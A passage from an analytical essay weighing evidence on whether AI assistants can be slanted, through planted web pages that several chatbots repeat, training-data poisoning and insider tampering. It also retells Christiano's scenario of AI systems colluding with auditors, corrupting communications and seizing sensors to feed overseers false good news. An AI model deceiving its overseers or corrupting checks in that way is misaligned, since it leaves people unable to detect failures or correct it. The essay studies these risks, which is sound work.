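The incident is also weak evidence about deliberate tampering. The test scenario changed the displays but not the satellites or radars, which an attacker with enough access would have tried to corrupt too. As in the earlier example of water tests, agreement between instruments means less when one tamperer could control them all. If there is a 1% chance that an attacking enemy has first blinded both the satellites and the radars, a lack of detections can reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of at most 100, however reliable the sensors otherwise are. An enemy has most reason to blind them just before a real attack, when a commander most needs them.

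### When the checks share a source

Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that stacking AI safety methods helps only to the extent that the methods fail independently. The same is true of a reader's sources. Vinci advises people to compare newspapers and to check one chatbot's answer against another's. Checking a second chatbot is less reliable than checking a second newspaper with its own reporters, because both chatbots may find the same planted page.

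When Guerra and colleagues put false claims on an established site, the planted material turned up in 78% of Gemini's answers and 52% of Sonar Pro's. The two systems answered the same questions, so both must have used or linked to the planted page on at least 30% of them. On those questions, someone who checked one system's answer against the other's would have found apparent confirmation.

Many people don't look beyond a chatbot's answer. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. In Pew's survey, most people who used chatbots for election information did so to check what they had heard elsewhere.

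How long an error lasts depends partly on whether people encounter evidence against it. Argentine households could correct their government's inflation figures because they bought food every week. Few people have such first-hand knowledge of a distant war or a new drug's side effects. In the Talarico case, fact-checkers corrected the chatbots within days, but only because journalists were following the race.

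Paul Christiano imagined an extreme version of this problem in a 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. AI systems run factories, investments and armies too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by their results. Early on, the systems running a factory collude with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and in a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the city's communications so that everything looks fine.

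People respond sensibly by adding cameras and satellites, auditing the auditors, and penalising systems whenever fraud is discovered, and this works for years. But AI systems gradually come to build the sensors, run the communications and investigate the complaints, and they have all learned to make sure nobody reports a problem. In the end they seize or destroy the sensors and feed themselves false good news indefinitely, in a way that "leaves no trace on any of our reports", and the people who might have objected are dead or powerless.

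The story shows how each reasonable repair could remove another independent check. It is not a forecast, and Christiano wrote that he had made the technical problem harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He thought the story would be much less frightening if progress were slow, because people would have time to solve these problems. But if the systems had some other goal and behaved well only to gain power, he thought adding or hardening sensors would help much less, although there might be more technical ways out. The experiments on tampering give limited support to the early part of the story, in which systems cheat and people catch them, but the final part, in which AI systems corrupt every check at once, remains a thought experiment.

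### When the warning does the damage

Warnings about corrupted AI can also stop people from accepting good information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as whether "Buy American" policies make the country richer. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that its training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

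Without a warning, a truthful argument lowered agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it lowered agreement by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who had read the strongest warning also wrote more, argued more, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

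The autocomplete experiments found that warnings did not protect people from a real bias. Together, these studies suggest that warnings may weaken honest, open arguments more than hidden slants. The evidence is tentative because the warnings and tasks were so different. One warning linked the AI to a political opponent before an open argument, which gives people a reason to resist, while the other concerned suggestions that appeared as people wrote.

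Developers and journalists can still warn people about corrupted data, but a specific warning is probably better than a general one. Argentines could correct the official inflation figure because they knew roughly how far off it was. Someone who has heard only that "AI is full of propaganda" doesn't know which answers to correct or by how much.

### Where the two sides differ

Both sides can accept the results of the experiments on slanted assistants, but they disagree about who could slant a system that matters and whether anyone would notice.

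| Point in dispute | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| Can an outsider slant a finished model through its training data? | Yes in some small models; results conflict on how much survives tuning |
| Can one planted page mislead several chatbots? | Yes, on invented subjects with no competing sources |
| Does a slanted assistant change decisions? | Yes, in mock budgets, minutes later |
| Do the effects last? | Mostly not after a single conversation; months of daily use remain untested |
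| Would officials notice an insider's slant? | None found |
| Could AI systems corrupt every check at once? | Only small experiments on parts of the problem |

The evidence mostly suggests that outsiders can have only limited effects. They can cause false answers on neglected subjects, and such an answer could be serious if it reached someone making an important decision. But there is little sign that they can change the answers leading models give everyone on well-covered subjects.

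The case for grave effects is stronger for insiders, because they can do what the experimenters did. It then depends on whether government staff still receive raw data, as the command centres did in 1979, or only an AI system's summary of it. The closest experimental evidence comes from Fisher and colleagues' study of ordinary users, who had no other sources in front of them. Nearly half of those with a slanted chatbot failed to recognise the slant.
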